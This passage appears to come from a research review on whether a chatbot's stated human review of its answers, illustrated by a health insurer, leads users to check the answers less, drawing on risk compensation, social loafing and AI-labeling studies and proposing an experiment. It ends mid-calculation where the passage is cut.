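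The results for helmets are similarly modest and inconsistent. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) reviews studies in which helmets either had no effect on cyclists' speed or made men, but not women, cycle faster. It also cites a meta-analysis in which helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any negative effect.

People therefore usually compensate only partly for added protection, and the effect is often too small to detect in injury statistics. Anti-lock brakes are the main exception. Several researchers explain this by distinguishing equipment that prevents accidents from equipment that makes them less severe. Drivers notice better brakes every time they use them, while an airbag does nothing until a crash. This explanation doesn't fit every case. Peterson and colleagues found that injury claims for car models with newly added airbags rose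 in some years, though they found no effect in others.

Output review is like brakes in that it is meant to prevent the error. A promise to pay the member's bill if the chatbot is wrong would be more like an airbag. But brakes invite compensation because drivers can feel them working, and users can't feel output review working when they read a line of text about it.

### Hedlund's conditions

Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely. People must notice the safety measure, it must affect them physically or mentally, they must have a reason to change their behavior, and they must be free to do so. If any of these is missing, they probably won't compensate.

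The insurer's line is visible, and most people in the Trusting News experiment noticed a message that was always on display. But members see only the claim of review, not the review itself.

Whether the line affects members is much less certain. Members see no change in how the chatbot works, so the line can only affect what they think. Reis and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot's medical advice as no more reliable when a doctor supervised it. If the insurer's members react the same way, the line fails Hedlund's condition, and members should take little extra risk in response to feeling safer. They might still check less because of social loafing.

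Reading a policy document is tedious, which gives members a reason to check less, but they may have to pay for the operation if the chatbot is wrong. The balance probably depends on the question. Someone asking about office hours has little to lose by trusting the chatbot, while someone facing a large surgical bill may call no matter what the page says. The insurer example also differs from seat belts because a member who skips the check usually pays for the mistake personally, whereas a driver who speeds up puts pedestrians in danger.

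The last condition holds almost completely. Nobody can make members open the policy document, and nobody will know if they don't, whereas speed limits and police place some limits on drivers.

Elvik adds that people are more likely to relax after a danger shrinks if they were already taking precautions against it. When a narrow road is widened, for example, the drivers who speed up are those who had slowed down for it. If most members never check the chatbot's answers, the insurer's line can't reduce checking by much. Any compensation would then come from the careful members, who are also the most likely to have caught the error about prior approval.

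### Brakes that drivers can feel

In a Canadian experiment with 81 people, Grant and Smiley showed some participants the extra control that anti-lock brakes provide. Those participants then drove faster through curves and accelerated harder than participants who had not seen the benefits.

The insurer's member gets no such demonstration, and even a run of correct answers doesn't show that anyone is reviewing them. If people compensate mainly for protection they have experienced, a printed claim of human review should affect their behavior less than brakes do.

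More worryingly, although the insurer's line might produce less carelessness than anti-lock brakes do, the lack of feedback could make that carelessness last longer. Drivers who overestimate their brakes will have some frightening moments and may slow down, but a member who overestimates the specialists may learn nothing until the bill arrives. Wilde allows for a lasting gap between the risk people accept and the risk they run if they consistently misjudge it, just as a house stays too cold when its thermometer reads too high. If the insurer's claim is empty, it adds no safety to offset the checks members skip, so any skipped check reduces safety overall.

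People may feel protected without holding any belief about the particular danger. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people did a laboratory task while wearing an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet could not protect them from anything in the task, and the researchers presented it only as a mount, yet the people who wore it took more risks. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet had unconsciously made them think of safety. If so, a reassuring line might make members less careful even if they never consider what the specialists do. But other psychologists have often failed to replicate this kind of unconscious influence, so it is a weak basis for a prediction about chatbots.

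Driving faster is also an odd comparison for failing to read a policy document. Studies of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, are closer because the driver's remaining task is to notice when the system gets something wrong. Stanton and colleagues found that people drove no faster and followed no more closely with the system on, so by the usual measures they were not compensating. But when the system failed, four of the twelve drivers hit the car in front. On a test track, Rudin-Brown and Parker had 18 drivers watch for the brake lights of the car ahead and press the brake themselves. With adaptive cruise control on, the drivers reacted within a safe time about a third less often.

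Warnings about the system's limits did not solve the problem. In a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers approached a line of stationary traffic, which cruise control of this kind could not detect. Those using it had received information about what it could not do, but they still braked too late and crashed more often than unassisted drivers, apparently because they expected the system to handle the situation.

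## Social loafing: checking less because someone else checks

The insurer's member may suspect that the chatbot is wrong about the knee surgery and still not check the policy document, because checking seems to be the specialists' job or because another check would add little. Drivers who expect cruise control to handle stopped traffic have misjudged the danger, but the member could skip the document without feeling any safer.

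The earliest evidence for social loafing comes from rope-pulling experiments. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, recounts Ringelmann's 1913 finding that pairs fell 7 percent short of their combined strength, groups of three 15 percent, and groups of eight 51 percent. Some of that loss could have come from people pulling at different moments, but Ingham and colleagues later found that people also pulled less hard when they were alone and believed others were pulling too. Believing that others are helping can therefore reduce effort even when nobody is, and a false claim of human review would have to work the same way to make users less careful.

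Karau and Williams reviewed this research in 1993 and argued that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to lead to something they value. Having a partner can weaken that expectation, because the job may get done without that effort. Sharing a task also makes it harder to see who did what, so people may expect neither credit nor blame.

### Effort, duty and good sense

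Diffusion of responsibility is the related idea that people feel less obliged to act because others could act instead. Social loafing is a drop in effort, which can happen without that feeling. A health plan member could feel entirely responsible for a medical bill and still put less work into checking what the plan covers.

Checking less can also be justified reliance, meaning that someone else does the job well enough. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 in every 100 coverage questions wrong, and specialists correct eight of those errors before members see them. A member who finds half of the errors that reach them would catch five per 100 answers without the specialists, but only one with them. Checking takes the same time but catches a fifth as many errors, so a sensible member might check less.

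Researchers can roughly separate loafing from sensible reliance on another checker by pairing people with partners they have no reason to think are better than themselves. They can then test whether the pair catches more errors than one person would alone.

### Two operators in a Berlin control room

Psychologists at Technische Universität Berlin have run experiments of this kind since 2007, using a simulated control room for a chemical plant. In the 2016 version, participants do mental arithmetic to order chemicals, open and close valves to change a coolant, and monitor an automated system. The system reports the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and its planned response. The experimenters say it is reliable but not perfect. To verify a report, participants have to click open two pieces of raw data, which takes time away from their other tasks.

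Domeinski and colleagues (2007) compared people who believed they were monitoring the automation alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. The second group verified significantly fewer reports and was more likely to miss a failure, according to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016). But people working alone did so well that a pair had little room to do better, so the experiment could not show whether adding a second person helped.

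Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, randomly assigned 46 people to three groups. The first group worked alone. The second was told that a crewmate would monitor the automation in parallel. The third was told this too, and also that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and give feedback on it. The second group checked the automation less than both other groups and missed more of the surprise failures.

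Loafing also depends on what people hear about their partner. In a 2011 study by Marold, which Bertović describes, participants loafed when they heard that their partner was motivated to do well, but worked harder to make up for a partner they heard might be slacking. Psychologists call this extra effort social compensation. The insurer's line is much more like the message about a motivated partner.

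Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether two people verify more of an automated system's reports than one person does. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, worked either alone or with a crewmate at the next workstation, behind a partition. Those with a crewmate learned that only the team's performance would count. The automation made 144 reports over 48 minutes, all of them correct. People working alone fully verified 112 reports on average, while people with a crewmate verified 85 each. Counting every report that at least one member verified, pairs averaged 125, which was not significantly more than the 112 for people working alone.

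Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but 36 participants are too few to establish that. If both partners had verified as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 reports together. Real pairs covered 125, so by this rough calculation loafing removed about half of the expected gain. Less encouragingly, people working alone verified slightly more as the session went on, while people with a crewmate verified slightly less.

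Participants with a crewmate knew they weren't solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported feeling about as liable and as motivated as everyone else. If a company surveyed its users and found that they still felt responsible for checking, it could easily miss that they were checking less.

The automation never failed in that experiment, so there were no errors to miss. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that also measured how many failures people found. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. As a pair, they did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback after the experiment, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

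These experiments resemble the insurer example more closely than anything from road safety. A machine gives an answer, the evidence is a click or two away, and the user hears that another human is checking as well. Participants had no particular reason to think the crewmate was better than they were, so reliance on a superior checker is a poor explanation. (Even an equal partner makes each check somewhat less valuable, though, so good sense may account for part of the drop.)

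### First in line or second

The Berlin crewmates worked in parallel, but the insurer's specialists would read an answer either before or after the member does. Members who assume the specialists have already read it would consider themselves the second reader, while those who assume the specialists will read it later would consider themselves the first.

The evidence of loafing is stronger for the person who checks second. In an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports that second checkers who saw that the first was working almost without error checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

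But they had learned this from experience. The insurer's member sees no record of the specialists' work, though a long run of correct answers might be just as reassuring.

People who check first may be less inclined to loaf. Bertović asked 29 researchers and trainees in materials testing to look for flaws in ultrasound images of parts of copper canisters for storing spent nuclear fuel. Each person did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing that a partner would repeat it afterwards. They found and measured the flaws equally well both times. But they missed only about one flaw in 37, so the task may have been too easy to reveal any loafing.

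In Bertović's other experiment, 55 people checked a report supposedly written by an earlier inspector. The report contained 13 errors, such as missed flaws and wrong measurements. Some participants were told that the inspector had long experience, but this had no detectable effect. Participants found flaws that the inspector had missed, removed false alarms, and rated their own work as better than the inspector's. Nobody worked alone, so participants might still have checked less than they would have alone.

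The inspector's visible mistakes seem to have mattered more than the description of the inspector. That is a problem for the insurer's member, who never sees the specialists make a mistake and so has no evidence to weigh against the line on the page.

In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had students look for 12 errors in transcripts. Some worked alone, and others believed a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer would check the same transcript before or after them. Students made more errors when they thought the other checker was reliable. Accountability made them more accurate and led them to spend longer on the task.

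### Looking without seeing

Loafing need not show up in how long people spend checking. In the experiment behind *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. The images were blurry except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each image people uncovered and how long they took. Some students worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had apparently marked the defects in red, and had to find whatever it had missed. (Panda only pretended to inspect the boards.)

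Panda's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the experiment but left out five defects in the last quarter. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, and students working after Panda found 3.3.

Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Students working after Panda had apparently moved the square over defects without noticing them. The paper compares this with a 2012 study by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, in which people opened the information that would have exposed an automated system's error, but missed the error and did not know what the information had been.

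If chatbot users behave the same way, an insurer could not use click counts to measure how carefully members check its chatbot's answers. A member might open the policy document and scroll to the right page but miss the clause about prior approval. Members could catch a smaller share of errors even if they checked as often as before.

This result needs more caution than those of the control-room experiments. The reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .06, just above the usual threshold. The researchers had predicted that people working with the robot would search less, but participants did not. Lack of practice could also explain the result. Students working alone had spent most of the session finding unmarked defects, while those working after Panda had encountered none. They could have become worse at spotting defects, or stopped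 expecting any, without thinking of Panda as a teammate.

Richardson, an outside critic whom SHRM quotes from New Scientist, rejects the idea that humans and robots collaborate in this way and argues that workers who think a tool can do something simply let it. The numbers give this view some support. The students who relied on Panda were less attentive, but relying on it was hardly foolish. Panda's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who left them in place and found 3.3 more would end up with about 98 percent of the defects, compared with about 80 percent for students working alone.

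In an earlier experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis found no loss of performance. People filled gift bags with cotton balls just as quickly and accurately with a robot partner as on their own, although they tended to report less effort. Laboratory studies may understate the problem, because participants know that somebody is studying them. The Berlin researchers told Robohub that they expect motivation to fall much further on long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback.

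### When another guard makes things worse

In most of these experiments, a second checker was at worst useless, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could backfire. A larger force is more likely to include someone secretly helping the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to act, and people at a site that seems well protected may take more risks, a form of risk compensation.

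Engineers add backup parts because independent failures rarely coincide. If a part fails one time in ten, two independent parts both fail one time in a hundred. Human guards, however, know about each other, so how hard each one works can depend on how many others there are.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. A lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With two guards, each is 60 percent effective, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on how one models the lost effort. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force never collapses. The two assumptions work out as follows:

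| Number of guards | Combined effectiveness, Sagan's assumption | Combined effectiveness, Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn points out that no public data show how strong the effect is. Guards might even fight harder in a larger force, because they would no longer expect to lose. In a computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), shirking made additional guards less useful, but the whole system backfired because of the risk that they would introduce a shared point of failure. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, finds that free riding can be enough to make a larger team less reliable. Whether it does depends on how burdensome monitoring is and how much of that burden people avoid by relaxing a little.

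Even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption, a member and one specialist together would catch more errors than a member alone. But if the insurer claims that a specialist checks and none does, a member who relaxed as much as Sagan's guards would catch only 60 percent of errors instead of 75 percent, and nobody would catch the rest.

### AI as the teammate

Recent studies of loafing in human-AI teams mostly test whether people slack off because an AI shares the work. In the insurer example, the member would instead be leaving the work to a human who checks the AI. The studies can still help show whether a label can change how carefully people review the same piece of work.

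Fortune (2026) reports an experiment by Boston Consulting Group with more than 1,200 professionals in finance and human resources. Everyone reviewed the same document, which contained several errors. Depending on the group, the researchers attributed it to a human employee, an AI tool, or a named AI "employee". Reviewers in the AI employee group found fewer errors and felt less accountable.

The magazine Success describes a similar experiment with 813 usable responses, in which the differences were small overall. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee monitored work from the AI teammate 16 percent less intensively than work from an unnamed AI tool. They also relied more on other people to catch what they missed. The insurer's line might encourage much the same behavior, but these managers chose to involve others without being told that others would check.

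*Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two studies with 400 participants each, one on screening venture capital investments and one on content moderation. Calling the AI a teammate instead of a tool increased loafing in both. The content moderation study also varied how accountable participants were for their work, to test whether accountability could counter the effect.

Other results are mixed. *Idle Minds* (2025) found that loafing depended on whether people perceived an AI as present and how confident they were in their own knowledge. In *Generative AI as a Teammate* (2026), Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks had 28 people brainstorm with a chatbot in groups of four. Some left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to develop their own ideas, and the researchers concluded that AI does not inherently increase loafing. In *When robots reshape teams*, a study of search-and-rescue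 teams, adding a robot did not reduce people's mental workload or change how many victims the teams identified.

People who put less effort into one part of a task may also have moved on to another. In the field experiment *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), more than 2,200 people produced advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Those with an AI partner personally made about 60 percent fewer edits to the text, but each submitted 50 percent more ads. A member who stops checking the chatbot's answers might similarly spend the time comparing surgeons, which would look like carelessness in an experiment that measured only checking.

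### An unseen reviewer and an ungraded user

None of these experiments tested an oversight claim on a chatbot page. The Berlin operators in the 2016 experiment met their crewmate and then sat near them, while the insurer's member has only a sentence about "our specialists", which may make the task feel much less shared. But the rope-pulling experiments suggest that people loaf even if they only believe they have partners.

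The member also has more to lose than participants in the 2016 experiment, where a missed check only lowered a team score. The member could end up paying for an operation. If Karau and Williams are right that people make an effort for outcomes they value, high stakes should make loafing less likely. Richardson suspected that a bonus would have made the circuit-board inspectors try harder.

In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, an experiment on when people check information, raising the bonus per correct answer from 20 cents to a dollar did not significantly increase either checking or accuracy. Because a dollar is much less than a surgical bill, this result is better evidence about how people check answers on office hours than on knee surgery.

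Individual feedback restored effort in Berlin, but neither the insurer's members nor the users of a plain chatbot get feedback on their checking, so its absence doesn't make loafing more likely among members than among those users. In the laboratory, joining a team meant that a person's own work no longer stood out. The insurer's line can only make members' checking seem less necessary, because that checking was already invisible.

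This difference could matter a good deal, because when the Berlin participants expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, even though a crewmate still made their checks partly redundant. Much of the loafing may therefore have come from feeling that nobody would notice, and the 25 percent drop in the number of failures found is probably too high an estimate for the insurer's members.

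The specialists' position is more like that of the Berlin operators. They may also loaf if they assume that members will read the policy themselves. But the insurer employs them, so it can slip known errors into their queue and tell each specialist how many they caught. It can't give similar feedback to a member who may ask about one operation and never use the chatbot again.

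## Verification: whether users check less after an oversight claim

The Berlin operators checked less when they had a crewmate, but they were monitoring a simulated chemical plant. Studies of oversight claims about AI have mostly measured trust. To learn whether the insurer's line makes members less careful, a researcher would have to show it to some members but not others and record who opens the policy document. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

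Blanchard and colleagues' 2026 review covers 18 studies in which people used AI for tasks such as searching for products or getting medical advice. They classified all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. The studies varied features such as source citations, expressions of uncertainty and warnings, but none varied whether users were told that humans review the answers.

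The review argues that promoting an AI tool as "already vetted" encourages people to treat its output as checked, but it cites no test of this. Blanchard and colleagues write that showing whether organizations' chatbots lower scrutiny at all, for example compared with ordinary search, "requires evidence that the field has yet to produce".

Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment in which people asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on a chatbot's wrong answers when it explained its answers. They suggest that an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. A line about specialist oversight might discourage checking in the same way, though it gives no information about the particular answer.

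Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) write in *Usable Is Not Enough* that researchers also seldom ask whether people trust unchecked output from systems that include human review. They had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with an AI tool for reviewing research papers, which required the user to approve its work at several points. Afterwards, 35 percent rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. But the participants did the reviewing themselves, and nobody used a version without the approval steps, so the study can't show whether those steps affected trust.

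### Human labels and bad arguments

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, though it concerns authorship rather than oversight. 505 people in the United States judged 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see either the same label on every comment or no labels. Humans had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

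Participants rated how logical each comment was, and later how much they trusted the commenter, both on five-point scales. A lower logic rating for the flawed comments means that participants were better at recognizing the flaws.

| Label on the comments | Logic rating of flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
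| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

People rated badly argued comments much more leniently when they thought a human had led the writing, but sound comments received similar ratings under every label. Those given the human labels also spent about 25 minutes on the comments, compared with 28 minutes for everyone else, or roughly six seconds less per comment. Yet they were about as confident in their judgments as people who saw the AI labels.

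The label most like the insurer's claim, "AI with human assistance", did not produce this kind of carelessness, which critics of advertised oversight fear. Participants understood the label to mean that humans had refined an AI's ideas, and on average they rated flawed comments only 0.06 points higher than under the plain AI label. Members might therefore be less careful if an insurer wrote "Our specialists answer your questions with help from AI" than if it wrote that specialists review the assistant's answers.

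The experiment is a limited guide to verification. Participants had nothing to look up, and the researchers had introduced them to logical fallacies and asked them to rate every comment's logic. It therefore measured how well people scrutinize a text when asked to, but the insurer's members have to decide for themselves whether to look for mistakes. "Assistance" also implies less checking than "review" does, because an assistant might only tidy the wording.

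People may respond more strongly to a verdict on a particular item than to a general claim of oversight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Because the predictions came from an AI, the finding applies to human review only by analogy. The analogy is closer for a green tick beside an answer about knee surgery than for a general oversight notice at the bottom of the window.

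### Paying a token to see the source

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* comes closest to a direct test because it showed readers a statement of human review and recorded what they checked. The final analysis covered 34 people who read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. After each article, they could spend a token to see the original story's headline and its publisher's logo. The researchers told them that tokens were limited, although nobody could run out.

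Each participant read four articles without a notice and then eight with one. About half saw a single line about the use of AI, and the others saw a detailed notice that also mentioned human review. On lightly edited articles, the detailed notice read, "All content was reviewed, edited, and approved by a human journalist before publication."

Readers spent an average of 0.309 tokens per article on checking when there was no notice, 0.415 with the single-line notice, and 0.459 with the detailed notice, which said that humans had reviewed the AI's work. They checked more with the detailed notice than with the single line, which suggests that the mention of human review did not make them much less careful.

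The comparison with no notice is hard to interpret, however, because readers also learned from the detailed notice that AI had worked on the article. The insurer's members already know that AI is involved.

Comparing the two notices removes part of this problem, since both disclosed AI use. Readers spent 0.044 more tokens per article with the detailed notice, or about one extra check for every 23 articles, and with so few readers chance could easily produce that difference. It also varied with the kind of article. Going by the published averages, readers of lightly edited articles spent about 0.51 tokens with the detailed notice and 0.41 with the single line. For articles that AI had largely written, which are more like a chatbot's answers, they spent about 0.40 and 0.42. The detailed notice on lightly edited articles also mentioned that AI had made "fact-check suggestions", which may have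 worried some readers.

Session order is another problem, because the articles without a notice always came first. People who think their tokens are limited have a reason to save them early and use them up later. Eight readers said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. Four said they had spent one to see how the system worked, which may instead have raised early spending. Some of the increase after the first session might have happened without any notices.

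Readers also spent tokens for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. In interviews, 22 of the 34 said interest in the topic had led them to spend at least one token, while 19 mentioned trust and four the use of AI. Readers could learn little about an article's accuracy from a headline and a logo. The researchers did not plant errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra checks would have caught any.

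The researchers excluded six of the original 40 participants for not noticing or reading the notice in at least one session, even though everyone was told to read it. The results therefore describe people who read the notices, which many visitors to an insurer's website won't do. The experiment is weak evidence against a large drop in checking, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Trusting a chatbot and checking it anyway

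Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no sign that people check less when they trust more, which one version of the worry about oversight claims assumes. The study surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day. Respondents rated their agreement with the statements that they generally trust the chatbot's answers and that they double-check its information before acting on it. The correlation between the two ratings was .01, which means there was almost no linear relationship.

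About 67 percent of respondents said they double-checked the answers, while 37 percent said they trusted them. One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot but always checked its response. Pyae compares this kind of checking to proofreading, which careful writers do whether or not they expect to find mistakes. If members check out of habit, the insurer's oversight claim could increase their trust in the chatbot without reducing how much they check.

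But the correlation depends partly on five people who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, perhaps without reading them. Someone who ticks "agree" every time appears both to trust and to check, which can hide a tendency for trusting people to check less. When Pyae removed these five, the correlation changed to −.12, with a plausible range of −.28 to .04. That range still includes no relationship, but it also includes a modest negative one.

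*When Should I Trust This?* (Pyae, 2026) also relied only on people's own reports of how much they checked. Respondents reported double-checking AI answers to a moderate degree, but their other responses indicated that they did not do so consistently. Three quarters of them came from computing or engineering, where people may learn to check their work, whereas an insurer's members are a much more varied group.

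A correlation across people also can't show what happens when one person's trust changes. People who use chatbots for important work might trust them more and check them more than casual users do, but each might still check less after reading a reassuring line. The survey had no questions about human review, and it provides little evidence about social loafing.

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues showed screenshots of a chatbot to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over and measured both what they intended to do and what they did. The half who saw versions with source labels and a reminder to verify the answer expressed a stronger intention to verify, averaging 4.72 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.41 among the others.

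Yu and colleagues also recorded who opened an optional panel of source information. In the group with the reminder, 42 percent opened it, compared with 27 percent of the others, but after statistical adjustment the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The evidence was therefore clear for intentions but inconclusive for behavior. They also point out that opening the panel shows curiosity about sources, not verification. The reminder encouraged users to check, so the study did not test the effect of claiming that someone else had checked.

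### When some answers carry a label

An oversight claim might also affect how people treat answers that nobody has reviewed. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. They propose that this happens because readers assume a false story without a warning has been validated.

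According to MIT News, 6,739 US residents in two online experiments saw true and false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Adding "Verified" tags to the true stories eliminated the effect, presumably because a story with no tag then looked unchecked instead of approved.

These experiments concern fact-checks of news, but an insurer could create similar conditions. Suppose its specialists read one answer in 50 and post a visible correction whenever they find a mistake. Members who see these corrections may assume that specialists have also read all the uncorrected answers, including the reply about knee surgery, and found nothing wrong.

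If the insurer instead marked each reviewed answer as "checked by a specialist", the unmarked answers might seem less reliable than before. Members might then check the unmarked answers more and the marked ones less. A study of only the marked answers would then overestimate the overall drop in checking.

Studies of AI labels disagree about whether a label affects the items around it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post combined a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw labels on the AI-generated images, sometimes with deliberate labeling mistakes.

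The labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI-generated images. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI-generated ones. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, although it described only the origin of the image.

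Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the implied truth effect could explain why people believed false claims more when they appeared with human-made images. Another possible explanation is that the labels drew attention to the dangers of AI and away from older kinds of deception. They note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover in an experiment with AI labels on news headlines. Images may work differently from text, and if so, the headline study is the better guide to chatbots.

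In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, with or without a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but did not make people more worried about online misinformation in general. Each person read only one article, so the experiment could not test how a label affects how people judge unlabeled items beside it.

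A label's effect may also depend on what people believe about the other items they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which attributing an Airbnb host profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Similarly, a "checked by a specialist" mark may have little effect until members realize that some answers lack it.

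Incomplete labeling is common. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of four social media platforms in which only 61 percent of test uploads with standard signals of AI origin received a label. An insurer could label more reliably because it controls its own website. But its members also use other chatbots, and nobody has tested whether a claim of human review on one chatbot affects how carefully people check another's answers.

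### The missing experiment

A direct test would use a working chatbot and people with a reason to get the answers right. Participants could play members of a health plan who have ten decisions to make, such as whether to book an operation now or seek approval first. They would have the policy document two clicks away and earn a bonus for each correct decision. Everyone would learn that the assistant is an AI, and the researchers would randomly choose what else each person reads under the chat window:

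| Group | Text under the chat window |
|---|---|
| Plain | This assistant uses AI. |
| Filler | This assistant uses AI. Our specialists work in three cities. |
| Output review | This assistant uses AI. Our specialists review its answers. |
| Institutional oversight | This assistant uses AI. Outside experts evaluate the model behind it. |

The filler text would show whether people react to any mention of specialists. Each participant would see only one version, so the order of the versions could not affect the results. The chatbot would give every group the same answers, and nobody would correct them. The claim shown to the output review group would therefore be false, and the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

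The missing experiment would include some wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) is a partial model. It made about 30 percent of an AI's answers incorrect and recorded how accurately and quickly people judged them. But participants had to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, so checking was the whole task. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom ask whether a statement is true unless prompted. The missing experiment should therefore ask people what they would do about the operation and never mention errors. A lower error rate would also help, because people who catch several mistakes early may stop believing in the specialists.

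The software would log whether participants opened the policy document, which clauses they had on screen and for how long, and whether they asked the chatbot again or searched elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording verification attempts separately from successful verification, and the circuit-board experiment with the robot Panda shows why. Participants' final decisions would show whether they relied on the chatbot.

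Skepticism is harder to measure, because asking people whether they doubt an answer may make them doubt it. The researchers could ask participants at the end how likely they had thought an error was, and whose job they had thought it was to find one. The answers might help distinguish risk compensation from social loafing, although the Berlin operators reported feeling just as liable when they were checking less.

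The experiment would need far more than 34 people. If 40 percent of the plain group opened the policy document and the claim reduced this to 30 percent, the researchers would need about 360 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A drop to 35 percent would require nearly 1,500 per group. They should also test the task beforehand to confirm that enough people check without the claim, because otherwise checking cannot fall much.

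The main analysis should include people who never noticed the oversight claim, since many of the insurer's members won't notice it either. If the output review group opened the document less often than the plain and filler groups, that would be direct evidence that an oversight claim reduces checking. If it opened the document just as often but found fewer errors, people would be reading less carefully. Less checking in the institutional oversight group would be more troubling, because the experts mentioned in that group's claim never read the answers.

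A test on real members, who could face a surgical bill, would be more convincing. An insurer that employs reviewers could run one without deceiving anyone. It could show the oversight claim to a random half of its members and count how many in each half open the policy document or call before booking an operation.

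## Net harm: when lost user care outweighs the review

Even if an experiment showed that telling members about the specialists' review makes them check answers less, members might still act on fewer wrong answers than they would with no review, because the specialists catch some. Announced review could therefore be safer than the chatbot alone but less safe than silent review, in which the specialists do the same work and the insurer doesn't mention it.

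### The break-even point

Let u be the share of errors that members catch when the page doesn't claim human review, v the share they catch after reading that claim, and r the share that reviewers catch. With a plain chatbot, members miss 1 − u of the errors. If members and reviewers miss errors independently, the share that gets past both is (1 − r)(1 − v).

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses the same multiplication to argue that imperfect AI can make laboratories safer. A researcher who spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI that spots 70 percent would together miss 6 percent. But that figure assumes the researcher stays as alert as before. If having the AI made the researcher a quarter less likely to spot a hazard, the pair would miss 12 percent, which is twice as many but still fewer than the 20 percent the researcher would miss alone.

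Nobody has measured how many errors an insurer's members catch, so these numbers are only illustrations. Announced review lets through as many errors as the plain chatbot when v = 1 − (1 − u)/(1 − r), where u is the share of errors members catch without the claim of human review, v is the share they catch with it, and r is the share reviewers catch. If members catch 60 percent without the claim and reviewers catch half, members' catch rate can fall to 20 percent before more errors get through than without review. If reviewers catch a tenth, it can fall only to about 56 percent.

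As a pessimistic example, suppose the claim lowers members' catch rate by 25 percent, as sharing the work did in the Berlin control room. It then falls from 60 to 45 percent. Out of every 100 wrong answers, these would get through:

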